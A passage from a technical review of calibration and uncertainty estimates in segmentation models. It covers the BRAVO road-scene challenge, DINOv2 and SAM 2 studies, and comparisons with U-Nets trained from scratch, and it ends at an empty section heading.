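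This may also explain why textures, which helped single models, often harmed ensembles. They worsened calibration under shift on RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon, and even more on ordinary images. Averaging the members had already lowered confidence, and the textures probably lowered it too far. The team therefore recommends textures only for single models. For ensembles, they recommend fine-tuning the members and applying ordinary temperature scaling to each one before averaging.

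Such an ensemble takes about three times as much computation as a single model to classify an image. Its members also came from different pretraining methods, so it might combine DINOv2, CLIP and a masked-reconstruction encoder. These encoders learned from different images with different objectives, which could make their mistakes less alike. The team did not compare mixed ensembles with three fine-tuned copies of one encoder, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on using different foundation models.

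## Road-scene segmentation in the BRAVO challenge

A driving system needs a label for every pixel, whereas the classifiers that Roschewitz and colleagues trained give one label per image. It needs these labels in fog and at night as well as in good weather, and it should detect objects that were absent from its training data. The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested segmentation networks on all of this. A fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder won, largely because it detected unknown objects so well. In the contest's most controlled comparison, DINOv2 was far more accurate than an encoder with less pretraining, but it was no better calibrated.

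### The position in 2023

A year earlier, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) compared newer segmentation networks with older ResNet-based ones. All were trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime street scenes from 50 European cities. The team tested them on other Cityscapes images, on IDD, which shows streets in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and on ACDC, which shows scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night.

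Between Cityscapes and ACDC, the newer networks' segmentation error (100 minus the mean intersection over union, or mIoU) roughly doubled, while the ResNets' roughly tripled. But expected calibration error (ECE) rose about fortyfold for both groups, relative to the best-calibrated model on Cityscapes. The factor is large partly because ECE on Cityscapes was often below 1%, but an ECE near 20% on ACDC is still bad.

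Most of the newer networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k and the ResNets on ordinary ImageNet, so de Jorge and colleagues checked whether this mattered. They trained two networks from each starting point:

| Encoder | Pretraining | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, ACDC | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, IDD | ECE, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 80.4 | 58.8 | 0.8% | 5.5% | 19.0% |
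| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 81.6 | 60.6 | 0.8% | 5.3% | 20.1% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.4 | 47.5 | 0.7% | 5.2% | 19.5% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k | 76.5 | 46.7 | 0.7% | 5.2% | 19.6% |

Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images made almost no difference to calibration, with or without distribution shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had reported the same result for BiT classifiers on ordinary ImageNet images. On ACDC, the two encoders also had nearly the same ECE, although ConvNeXt's mIoU was more than 11 points higher.

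### A separate temperature for every pixel

A temperature fitted on Cityscapes images improved calibration on Cityscapes but did little to improve it on ACDC. De Jorge and colleagues therefore tried corrections that depend on the content of the image. The first sorts the calibration images into clusters, fits a temperature for each cluster, and gives a new image the temperature of the nearest one. This helped little when the calibration set contained only Cityscapes images, presumably because no cluster resembled a dark or foggy street. It worked well once the set included images from IDD and ACDC.

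Clustering can also worsen overall calibration even when it improves calibration within every cluster, as the team proved with a counterexample. Suppose two equally large clusters fall in the same confidence bin, one overconfident by 4 points and the other underconfident by 4. Their errors cancel, so the pooled ECE is zero. If separate temperatures leave both clusters overconfident by 2 points, each has improved, but the pooled ECE has risen to 2 points.

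The second correction, local temperature scaling, came from earlier work by Ding and colleagues. A small extra network reads the image $x$ and the segmentation model's scores $\mathbf{z}$, and predicts a temperature for each pixel $i$:

$$\hat{p}_i=\text{softmax}\bigl(\mathbf{z}_i/T_i(x,\mathbf{z})\bigr).$$

The extra network lowered ECE on the shifted sets, most of all on ACDC, even when it was trained only on Cityscapes images. For some models, it did better on ACDC than a single temperature fitted on ACDC itself. On Cityscapes, the single temperature still worked best. In another test on ACDC, an extra network given only the image did better than one given only the scores. This makes sense because darkness is visible in the image but may not be reflected in an overconfident model's scores.

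Local temperature scaling also improved error ranking on ACDC. Before any correction, the ResNets ranked errors best on Cityscapes and the newer networks did so on ACDC.

The team also tried to separate whole IDD and ACDC images from Cityscapes ones by the networks' average confidence. The more accurate networks tended to be worse at this, and a small ResNet-18 was best. This counts against the accurate networks less than it might seem, because high confidence is justified when a network still segments a foggy street correctly, and a user would hardly want an alarm then. Flagging particular unknown objects is the more useful test, and BRAVO is built around it.

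### How BRAVO scores a model

Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe the contest, which drew nearly 100 submissions. In the main track, Cityscapes was the only road-scene dataset that teams could train on, though they could evidently start from a pretrained encoder. The test images came in six groups:

| Test set | Content |
|---|---|
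| ACDC | Real scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Real scenes with objects rarely seen on roads |
| Synthetic objects | 656 scenes with inserted objects from 26 unknown classes |
| Raindrops | 500 scenes with artificial drops on the lens |
| Lens flare | 308 scenes with artificial flares |
| Out of context | 329 scenes with random backgrounds |

The last four are altered Cityscapes images, so they show the same streets and camera as the training data.

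Each entry gets two scores. The semantic score $S$ covers pixels of known classes. It is the harmonic mean of mIoU, one minus ECE, and four measures of how well confidence separates correct pixels from wrong ones. The unknown-object score $U$ combines three measures of how well low confidence picks out unknown objects, on the two test sets that contain them. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of both scores:

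$$\text{index}=\frac{2SU}{S+U}.$$

The index is the harmonic mean of the semantic and unknown-object scores, so a low score on either pulls it down sharply. One entry had a respectable semantic score of 66.3, but its unknown-object score of 22.5 brought its index down to 33.6.

Calibration has little influence on the index unless it is very poor. With the winner's other results held fixed, raising its ECE from 2% to 5% would lower its semantic score by only about 0.3 points. AUPR-Error (the area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrong pixels) affects the score much more, because it is usually the lowest of the six measures. Ranking pixels at random gives an AUPR-Error about equal to the error rate, so a model can do better on this measure by making more mistakes.

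### DINOv2 with one linear layer

In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) added a single linear layer to DINOv2 to turn each image patch's features into 19 class scores, then fine-tuned the whole network for 40 passes over Cityscapes. They enlarged the score map to full resolution, applied the softmax and submitted the highest probability at each pixel as the confidence, without recalibrating it.

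The best model from Kerssies and colleagues had an index of 77.9. In the organisers' table, the next team's best entry, PixOOD with a ResNet-101, had 61.2, which is 16.7 points lower. Their own ranking also lists a rival entry that combined several specialist models and had 67.8. The organisers' table leaves this entry out, and counting it would reduce the lead to 10.1 points.

Using DINOv2 did not by itself produce a high index. Two of the PixOOD team's other entries used DINOv2 features and had indices of 53.5 and 59.4, below the team's ResNet entry.

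Extra road-scene data did not help much either. A second track let teams train on up to seven road-scene datasets, and its winner scored only 62.6. The teams' methods could explain most of that difference, but two teams entered both tracks. PixOOD with the same decoder rose slightly, from 59.4 to 60.8. McGill University's best ensemble fell from 61.1 to 58.8, though the team also changed its mix of models.

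### The same small transformer with two kinds of pretraining

Kerssies and colleagues also trained a comparison model that gives better evidence about pretraining than the contest ranking does. It uses the same small vision transformer (ViT-S), linear decoder and fine-tuning recipe, but starts from DeiT III weights, which were trained to predict the labels of standard ImageNet.

| Measure | DINOv2 | DeiT III |
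|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 66.5 | 44.9 |
| ECE | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Error ranking, AUROC | 91.8 | 89.2 |
| Wrong pixels accepted when 95% of correct ones are | 44.3% | 54.2% |
| Unknown objects, AUPRC | 58.9 | 30.0 |
| Known pixels flagged when 95% of unknown ones are | 20.2% | 38.6% |
| BRAVO index | 69.9 | 54.1 |

AUPRC is the area under the same kind of curve, for finding unknown pixels. DINOv2 was much better at segmentation and at spotting unknown objects, and modestly better at ranking its errors. Its ECE was 0.8 points higher, which is probably too small a difference to mean much, since each figure comes from one model. But there is no sign that calibration improved.

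Roschewitz and colleagues often saw ECE fall along with the error rate, but here mIoU rose by more than 20 points and ECE did not fall. Choosing between these two models by ECE would mean picking the one that misclassifies far more of the scene and produces nearly twice as many false alarms while detecting the same share of unknown pixels.

The gap in mIoU may overstate the difference in pixel accuracy because mIoU is an average over classes. If DeiT III mostly fails on small or rare classes such as riders and trains, its mIoU drops sharply but its ECE hardly changes.

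DINOv2 also detects unknown objects better than DeiT III in real photographs, where the objects were not artificially inserted. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, which uses such photographs and measures only detection, DINOv2 scored 83.1 and DeiT III 50.1. DINOv2 had probably seen many such objects in pretraining, but this hardly matters for driving as long as the objects on real roads are also common in web images.

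Both encoders are pretrained, and Kerssies and colleagues trained no network from random weights, so their comparison cannot show whether either kind of pretraining is better than none. It also cannot show which part of DINOv2's pretraining helped. DINOv2 was trained on about a hundred times as many images as DeiT III, and without labels. Its small version was also trained to imitate the largest one, which is a form of distillation. Galil and colleagues found that distillation improves uncertainty estimates in classifiers.

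In the first version of the organisers' report, Vu and colleagues gave the DeiT III model an mIoU of 64.8, only about 2 points below DINOv2. The challenge's code repository, *BRAVO Challenge* (2024), announced corrections to five tables on 9 October 2024, and the corrected report matches the winners' own figure of 44.9 for DeiT III.

### Why the calibration errors are so low

An ECE of about 2% under shift is surprisingly low, given that de Jorge and colleagues reported figures near 20% for ACDC. The BRAVO figure is an average that includes the altered Cityscapes scenes, which are probably easier, but this cannot explain the whole difference. The DeiT III model averaged 1.7%, so even if it had no calibration error on the other test sets, its mean ECE on ACDC could be at most 8.5%, or 3.4% if the four weather conditions count as separate sets.

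Large-scale pretraining does not explain the low ECE, because the DeiT III model was pretrained only on ImageNet. The organisers suggested in the first version of their report that the plain vision transformer might contribute, but they removed this suggestion from the corrected version. The 2023 results also count against it, since Segmenter, which uses a large plain vision transformer, had an ECE of 18.6% on ACDC. The simple decoder, the fine-tuning recipe (the encoder's learning rate was a tenth of the decoder's) and the way the contest computes ECE are still possible explanations. Kerssies and colleagues do not settle the question.

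### The decoder changes what confidence means

Kerssies and colleagues also paired the largest DINOv2 encoder (ViT-g) with a more elaborate decoder, Mask2Former. Both columns use the same encoder and pretraining.

| Measure | Linear decoder | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| ECE | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Error ranking, AUROC | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| Wrong pixels accepted when 95% of correct ones are | 37.6% | 63.6% |
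| Unknown objects, AUPRC | 74.3 | 84.1 |
| Known pixels flagged when 95% of unknown ones are | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| BRAVO index | 76.1 | 64.5 |

Using Mask2Former as the decoder barely changed accuracy, but it clearly worsened calibration and error ranking and clearly improved unknown-object detection. On this evidence, the decoder affects ECE more than the choice between DINOv2 and DeiT III does.

The two decoders compute confidence differently. The linear decoder's softmax shares out its full probability among the 19 known classes, even on a sofa lying in the road. Mask2Former instead proposes a number of regions, or masks. At each pixel, mask $n$ has a score $m_n$ between 0 and 1 for whether it covers the pixel, and a probability $q_{n,c}$ that it shows class $c$. The confidence in class $c$ is

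$$s_c=\sum_{n} m_n\,q_{n,c}.$$

If one mask covers a pixel with a score of 0.98 and its probability for "car" is 0.97, the confidence in "car" is about 0.95. If no mask covers the sofa, every $m_n$ there is small, so the confidence in every class is small too. Kerssies and colleagues suggest that being able to leave a pixel uncovered makes unknown objects easier to detect. It also means that the values $s_c$ need not sum to 1, so there is less reason to expect them to behave as probabilities. It is unclear why they rank ordinary errors so much worse.

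De Jorge and colleagues had already seen much of this pattern in Mask2Former with a Swin encoder. It was their best model at detecting pixels of unknown classes in IDD, such as rickshaws and billboards. It was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes, though its ECE rose less under shift than other models' did, and its confidence was poor at separating correct from incorrect predictions on ACDC. The pattern therefore seems to come more from the decoder than from DINOv2.

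The winning group later ran another comparison on the same benchmark in *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025). Their new design, EoMT, also predicts masks but has no separate decoder. It feeds the mask queries (learned vectors that each represent one region) into the last four blocks of the transformer.

| Encoder and pretraining | Decoder | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, BRAVO | Unknown objects, AUPRC |
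|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ImageNet-21k labels | Mask2Former | 83.3 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| ViT-L, DINOv2 | Mask2Former with adapter | 84.5 | 78.0 | 68.7 |
| ViT-L, DINOv2 | EoMT | 84.2 | 77.2 | 89.7 |

The three models are almost equally accurate on Cityscapes, but both DINOv2 models score about 8 points higher under distribution shift. For unknown objects, replacing the Swin encoder with DINOv2 raised the score by 12 points, and replacing the decoder raised it by another 21. The decoder's details also seem to matter, since the 2024 entry that combined DINOv2 with a different variant of Mask2Former reached 84.1, though with a larger encoder.

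### Larger encoders and smaller patches

With the linear decoder, Kerssies and colleagues tested all four sizes of DINOv2, from about 20 million parameters to 1.1 billion:

| Encoder | mIoU | ECE | Error ranking, AUROC | Unknown objects, AUPRC | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 66.5 | 2.5% | 91.8 | 58.9 | 69.9 |
| ViT-B | 71.7 | 2.1% | 92.3 | 70.6 | 75.5 |
| ViT-L | 75.9 | 1.7% | 92.3 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
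| ViT-g | 77.6 | 1.8% | 92.3 | 74.3 | 76.1 |

Larger encoders segment better, and up to ViT-L they are also much better at detecting unknown objects. ViT-g has more than three times as many parameters as ViT-L but is slightly worse at detecting them. ECE falls slightly as encoder size increases, and error ranking stops improving after the second-smallest model.

The winning entry was a ViT-L that cuts the image into patches of 8×8 pixels. Compared with the same team's 16×16 version, it raised the unknown-object AUPRC from 76.7 to 81.7 and mIoU from 75.9 to 76.7. Its calibration and error ranking were slightly worse, with ECE rising from 1.7% to 2.0% and AUROC falling from 92.3 to 91.4.

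### Some submitted confidences were not probabilities

The ECE figures vary far more across teams, and many of them probably do not measure calibration in the usual sense. The contest asked for a confidence value at each pixel, stored as a whole number from 0 to 65,535. The *BRAVO Challenge* instructions required these values to be comparable across the images of a test set, but did not require them to estimate the probability that a prediction was correct, which is how ECE treats them.

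| Entry | Confidence submitted | ECE | Error ranking, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L, linear decoder | Softmax probability | 1.7% | 92.3 |
| PhyFea | Model output limited to the range 0 to 1 | 4.8% | 89.4 |
| PixOOD with ResNet-101 | Rescaled false-positive rate | 15.1% | 84.0 |
| McGill Ensemble A | Average of two softmax outputs | 38.6% | 92.6 |
| McGill Ensemble C | Average of three softmax outputs | 52.7% | 92.5 |

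PixOOD outputs a value tied to the false-positive rate on the training data. To store this value more precisely, the team stretched the range from 0 to 0.05 to fill 0 to 0.8. A value of 0.05 therefore became a "confidence" of 0.8, but there is no reason to expect 80% of such pixels to be correct.

The ensembles are more puzzling, because they had the two highest AUROCs for error ranking in the whole list and yet some of the worst ECEs. Ensemble A averaged one Mask2Former model with one model of another type, called HMSA, and Ensemble C added a second Mask2Former. The team applied a softmax to the outputs of each. Mask2Former's class scores normally lie between 0 and 1 already, and a softmax flattens such scores drastically. If one class has a score of 1 and the other 18 have 0, the result is

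$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+18}\approx 0.13.$$

If softmax was applied twice to the Mask2Former outputs, none of those models could contribute a confidence much above 13%, whatever its original confidence. Suppose that HMSA's average confidence was 98% and that each ensemble labelled 94% of pixels correctly. Ensemble A would then have an average confidence of about 56% and an ECE of about 38%, while Ensemble C would have an average confidence of about 41% and an ECE of about 53%. Both results are very close to the reported figures. Two assumed numbers can always be chosen to fit two results, but these are plausible, so a double softmax is a likely explanation.

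The organisers' own SegFormer-B5 baseline raises a similar doubt, with an average ECE of 30.7% in the contest. De Jorge and colleagues tested the same type of network, also trained on Cityscapes, and measured between 1% and 2% on Cityscapes and about 21% on ACDC. The contest average covers ACDC and several sets of altered Cityscapes scenes, so it should not be higher than the figure for ACDC alone unless the two studies computed confidence or ECE differently. Another baseline, a Mask2Former with a Swin-B encoder, had an ECE of 55.1% and an AUROC of 47.0, so its confidence ranked errors slightly worse than chance. The organisers' main table lists this baseline as RbA, a scoring function for Mask2Former outputs, so the submitted values were probably RbA scores for detecting unknown objects.

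The table therefore does not show that DINOv2 is thirty times better calibrated than an ensemble of older networks. Comparisons within the winning team are much safer, because all its linear-decoder models used the same softmax. But the team fitted no temperatures, so a simple correction such as temperature scaling might narrow the gap between the linear decoder and Mask2Former.

The faulty scale also affected the ranking. With an ECE of 2% and its other results unchanged, Ensemble C would have had a semantic score of about 73, higher than the best DINOv2 model's 70.8. Its index would still have been only about 65, because its unknown-object score was 58.2, compared with 88.1 for the winner. An ensemble of three older networks was therefore about as reliable as DINOv2 on known classes, but DINOv2 was clearly better at detecting objects outside those classes.

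Kerssies and colleagues proposed testing whether specialised methods for calibration and unknown-object detection still help when added to a foundation model. Later studies such as *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) examine that combination, again using Cityscapes with artificial rain and fog.

The contest continued in 2025 with the same test images and a new track in which teams may train only on synthetic road scenes, according to the host workshop's announcement, UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025). The organisers set a first deadline in June 2025 and planned a second round for later that year. The announcement gives no results, and the organisers do not seem to have published a report like the one for 2024.

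## Segmentation with SAM 2 and DINOv2: studies that lack one side of the comparison

Kerssies and colleagues trained no network from random weights for the BRAVO challenge, and most other segmentation studies also leave out part of the comparison. Some measure a foundation model's uncertainty but don't compare it with that of a task-specific network. Others train a task-specific network but report only how accurately each model outlines objects.

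### Four uncertainty methods on a SAM 2 encoder

The Segment Anything Model (SAM, unrelated to the optimiser of the same name) was trained on more than a billion object masks from 11 million images. Given a prompt, such as a click or a box, it outlines the object there without naming it. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich added a DPT decoder to the encoder of SAM 2, SAM's successor. The decoder merges features from four stages of the encoder into a full-size map of class scores. They fine-tuned this network separately on Cityscapes and NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs with 40 classes and only 795 training images. They also tested the Cityscapes network on Cityscapes images with artificial rain and fog. All the uncertainty results come from the smallest SAM 2 encoder, though the team reports the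 same trends with larger ones.

The team compared the plain network's softmax with four other methods. Dropout sampling leaves dropout switched on after training, runs each image through the network ten times and averages the probabilities. A partial ensemble shares one encoder among ten decoders, and each training step updates only one of them so that they develop differently. Test-time augmentation averages the predictions for flipped and rescaled copies of the image. Evidential learning needs a single pass, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_c\ge 0$ for each of the $C$ classes. The class probabilities $p_c$ and the overall uncertainty $u$ are then

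$$p_c=\frac{e_c+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{C}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{C}(e_k+1).$$

With 19 classes and no evidence, every class has a probability of 1/19 and $u$ is 1. With 171 units of evidence for "road" and none for anything else, the probability of "road" is 0.91 and $u$ is 0.1.

Each cell below gives the mIoU, then the ECE.

| Method | Cityscapes | Rain | Fog | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.6, 1.0% | 46.7, 5.1% | 54.0, 3.1% | 43.6, 16.8% |
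| Test-time augmentation | 76.8, 1.8% | 49.0, 0.8% | 56.5, 7.5% | 43.6, 3.0% |
| Dropout sampling | 76.1, 1.3% | 49.4, 5.3% | 54.5, 5.7% | 38.2, 13.2% |
| Partial ensemble | 74.4, 0.7% | 45.7, 7.1% | 51.1, 4.8% | 39.1, 11.2% |
| Evidential learning | 70.8, 5.0% | 40.9, 12.2% | 51.0, 14.3% | 37.9, 7.1% |

To measure uncertainty quality, the team split each image's pixels at the median entropy. The first figure in each cell below is the share of pixels in the more certain half that the network labelled correctly. The second is the share of all wrong pixels that fell in the less certain half, which would be about 50% if uncertainty were unrelated to errors.

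| Method | Cityscapes | Rain | Fog | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.6%, 76.2% | 92.7%, 80.9% | 89.5%, 80.1% | 82.1%, 81.3% |
| Test-time augmentation | 94.3%, 81.3% | 93.4%, 83.9% | 88.5%, 77.4% | 79.5%, 77.1% |
| Dropout sampling | 93.5%, 80.2% | 92.3%, 78.3% | 90.4%, 81.4% | 78.1%, 77.3% |
| Partial ensemble | 96.9%, 91.7% | 92.7%, 83.2% | 93.4%, 89.5% | 80.4%, 80.0% |
| Evidential learning | 84.4%, 51.1% | 89.7%, 75.1% | 83.6%, 67.1% | 76.0%, 74.5% |

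On ordinary Cityscapes images, the plain network was well calibrated but had the second-worst uncertainty quality, ahead only of evidential learning, which was barely better than chance at finding wrong pixels. The partial ensemble had the best calibration and uncertainty quality, but it took about five times as long to run and lost 2 points of mIoU, perhaps because each decoder received only a tenth of the training steps. On NYUv2, the plain network had the best uncertainty quality but by far the worst ECE, as one would expect if 100 passes over a small training set had inflated its confidence without much changing how it ranked its predictions by confidence.

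No method was best in every setting. Test-time augmentation nearly eliminated the calibration error in rain but more than doubled it in fog, even though it raised mIoU in both. Averaging predictions usually lowers confidence, so the plain network may have been clearly overconfident in rain and much less so in fog. Without labelled images from the new weather, a user could not have known whether test-time augmentation would improve calibration or worsen it.

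The uncertainty-quality figures need some caution. On Cityscapes, the half of its predictions that the plain network was most certain about had an error rate of 7.4% and contained 23.8% of all errors, which implies an overall error rate of about 15%. Networks with this mIoU usually mislabel only about 5% of Cityscapes pixels. The calculation may have counted pixels without a valid label as errors, although training ignored them. If so, the scores partly reward uncertainty about unlabelled areas, not just mistakes.

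More importantly, Landgraf and colleagues did not train the same network from random or ImageNet weights, so their results can't show what SAM 2's pretraining contributed. The SAM 2 network's ECE of 1.0% on Cityscapes is not unusually low, since de Jorge and colleagues measured 0.7% to 0.8% for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Landgraf and colleagues also did not use temperature scaling, which might have closed much of the gap between the methods on NYUv2.

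### Where SAM's uncertainty matches its errors

Other researchers have studied SAM 2 in its original role, outlining whatever object the user points to. Brouwers, Xing and Timans (2025), in *Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation*, assembled UncertSAM, a benchmark of eight datasets with more than 23,000 images. It includes shadows, camouflaged and transparent objects, lens flare and CT scans of the spleen. They froze the encoder, gave the model a box around each object, and estimated uncertainty in four ways: by altering the image, by shifting the box, by training a small extra network to predict the variance, and by a Laplace approximation. This last method draws new weights for the final layer from a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

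$$\theta_n\sim\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\,H^{-1}),$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves around $\hat\theta$. If a small change to a weight would raise the loss steeply, that weight barely varies between draws.

The team compared the uncertainty at each pixel with $|P-M|$, the gap between the predicted probability $P$ that the pixel belongs to the object and the true label $M$. The correlation was generally above 0.5, and was highest for the Laplace approximation and lowest for the variance network.

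Part of this agreement is automatic. Three of the methods measure uncertainty by the entropy of $P$, which peaks at $P=0.5$, where the gap is 0.5 whatever the truth is. When $P$ is close to 0 or 1, the entropy is low, and so is the gap unless the model has made a confident mistake. Only those mistakes weaken the correlation, and they are the ones a user most needs to catch. The variance network does not use entropy, which may be one reason it came last.

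Brouwers and colleagues also fed the Laplace uncertainty map back into SAM 2 for a second attempt at each mask. On lens flare, the mean intersection over union (IoU) rose from 42.8 to 46.2, but a uniform map gave 46.6. The uniform map did about as well on the other datasets. The improvement therefore came from averaging over the sampled weights or from the extra trained layer, not from information about where the model was uncertain.

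For whole masks, SAM outputs an estimate of the IoU. In *UncertainSAM*, Kaiser, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2025) found that the largest SAM 2 model's estimate had a correlation of only 0.49 with the true IoU on COCO. They trained small networks to predict the IoU from the model's internal features, which raised the correlation to 0.71 and added about 4 milliseconds to a 437-millisecond run. The table shows how well each estimate ranked the masks by need for correction, from 0 for the worst possible order to 100 for the best.

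| Test data | Training data of the added estimator | SAM's own estimate | Added estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS | DAVIS | 83.4 | 91.6 |
| ADE20k | ADE20k | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| COCO | COCO | 79.6 | 90.0 |
| SA-V | SA-V | 80.8 | 89.4 |
| MOSE | SA-V | 89.5 | 92.8 |

MOSE is the only dataset on which the estimator had no training images from the same source. Its lead over SAM's own estimate was 3 points there, compared with 8 to 17 on the other datasets. The smaller lead suggests that labelled images from the target data account for part of the gain, although SAM's own estimate also had less room for improvement on MOSE.

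Kaiser and colleagues also separated three causes of uncertainty: a model that is too small, a prompt that is too vague, and an ambiguous task. A click on a shirt, for example, could mean the shirt or the whole person. SAM proposes three masks and keeps the one with the highest estimated IoU. A dedicated estimator scored between 92 and 95 on the same scale at finding cases where SAM had kept the wrong mask, while SAM's own estimate scored between 59 and 71. The dedicated estimator did much worse at finding images on which a larger model would do better, scoring between 59 and 73.

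Even with a correlation of 0.71, masks with an estimated IoU of 0.8 may not average an actual IoU of 0.8. Neither SAM study has a task-specific control, and a fair one would be awkward to build because a network trained from random weights would also have to learn to follow prompts.

### DINOv2 and radiology models against training from scratch

Medical imaging research includes the controls that the SAM studies lack. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared the smallest DINOv2 encoder with two U-Nets trained from random weights, one plain and one with residual connections. U-Nets, the standard design in this field since 2015, have a convolutional encoder and decoder with direct links between matching layers. Both U-Nets used the training recipe of nnU-Net, a widely used framework that sets up a network to suit each dataset. For DINOv2, they used a single linear layer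 as the decoder and adapted the encoder with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

The models outlined skin lesions, polyps in colonoscopy images and tumours in breast ultrasound images. Each task had between 479 and 2,075 training images. The scores below are Dice coefficients, which are twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas. All eight test sets are separate from the training data.

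| Test set | Plain U-Net | Residual U-Net | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC-ColonDB (polyps) | 0.738 | 0.724 | 0.769 |
| ETIS (polyps) | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.698 |
| CVC-T (polyps) | 0.841 | 0.794 | 0.867 |
| BrEaST (breast) | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| BUS-UCLM (breast) | 0.632 | 0.598 | 0.705 |
| ISIC 2016 (skin) | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| ISIC 2017 (skin) | 0.834 | 0.836 | 0.872 |
| PH2 (skin) | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.925 |

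DINOv2 scored highest on all eight sets, but the sets are not fully independent. All 60 CVC-T images also appear in CVC-ColonDB, and two of the skin sets come from the same archive as the training images. DINOv2's leads over the plain U-Net on ISIC 2016 and PH2 are also smaller than the 0.013 difference between repeated runs of one model. On images from the training sources, DINOv2 had no advantage when all the training data were available. It averaged 0.878 on polyps, against 0.880 for the plain U-Net, and scored below both U-Nets on breast tumours.

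With its weights frozen, the pretrained DINOv2 encoder averaged 0.614 on the three external polyp sets, well below the plain U-Net's 0.737.

DINOv2 also missed more small lesions completely. Every test image contained a lesion, but the adapted model returned an empty mask for 13 polyp images and two breast images. The residual U-Net did so for four polyp images and the plain U-Net for none. This is probably because DINOv2 divides a 224-pixel image into a 16×16 grid of patches, so a polyp that fills 1% of the image covers only two or three of them. With a tenth of the polyp training data, DINOv2 missed 96 polyps in the two largest external sets, while the residual U-Net missed one. With all the training data, near-total failures of any kind (Dice scores below 0.1) were still less common with DINOv2 than with either U-Net.

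Kutlusan and Li report no measure of calibration or confidence, though one would help in interpreting the missed polyps. An empty mask means only that the predicted probability stayed below the cut-off at every pixel. A lower cut-off or an uncertainty map could alert the doctor if that probability reached 0.45 over the polyp, but not if it never rose above 0.01.

Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining on specialist images at a much larger scale in *nnFoundation*. They used masked reconstruction to pretrain a convolutional network and a transformer on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes. Across 34 segmentation datasets, the convolutional model's average Dice score was 1.9 points higher than that of nnU-Net trained from scratch on each dataset. None of the earlier 3D foundation models they tested beat nnU-Net. A Dice score depends on the final outline, so this gain does not show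 whether the underlying probabilities improved. They have released their models inside the nnU-Net framework, which should make it fairly easy to compare the calibration of pretrained and randomly initialised networks.

### Recalibrating networks trained on a single dataset

Any such comparison should include temperature scaling, because networks trained from scratch can benefit greatly from it. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) trained five nnU-Nets on each of three datasets and averaged their raw scores. They fitted each correction on 50 images. Local temperature scaling, the per-pixel method that de Jorge and colleagues also tested, appears twice below, once with raw scores as input and once with log-probabilities.

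| Method | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, aerial road maps | ECE, brain tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 6.3% | 1.7% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 5.8% | 1.6% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, one temperature | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Ensemble, local, raw scores | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Ensemble, local, log-probabilities | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Adding the same number to every class score leaves the softmax unchanged, but it can change the temperature that a network predicts from those scores. Using log-probabilities instead of raw scores removes this effect. The improvement was consistent across the three datasets, but statistically significant only for the ECE on road maps.

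Unlike temperature scaling, more flexible corrections can make the segmentation less accurate. Matrix scaling, which mixes the scores of different classes, changed the label of 3.8% of Cityscapes pixels and lowered the Dice score from 79.4 to 73.4.

On the brain tumours, temperature scaling cut ECE from 34.0% to 0.7%, but a second measure, which weights every confidence bin equally, rose from 0.096 to 0.167. The single temperature evidently improved calibration on the healthy background that fills most of each scan and worsened it in the rarer, more uncertain regions.

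Kirscher and colleagues report that on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images, the differences between methods persisted and often grew as the corruption became stronger. A well-chosen correction can therefore remain useful under shift, even for networks without pretraining. The result may not extend to real fog, snow and night scenes, since de Jorge and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on Cityscapes did little to improve calibration on such scenes in ACDC.

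The Cityscapes results from different studies are weak evidence that pretraining improves calibration, or that ImageNet is enough. A single nnU-Net trained from scratch had an ECE of 6.3%, while the networks pretrained on ImageNet or SAM 2's data had about 1%. But the studies calculated ECE differently, and nnU-Net's training loss gives half its weight to a Dice term, which rewards overlap and not accurate probabilities. Fitting one temperature on 50 images also lowered the nnU-Net ensemble's ECE to 1.2%.

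### Better outlines with worse confidence

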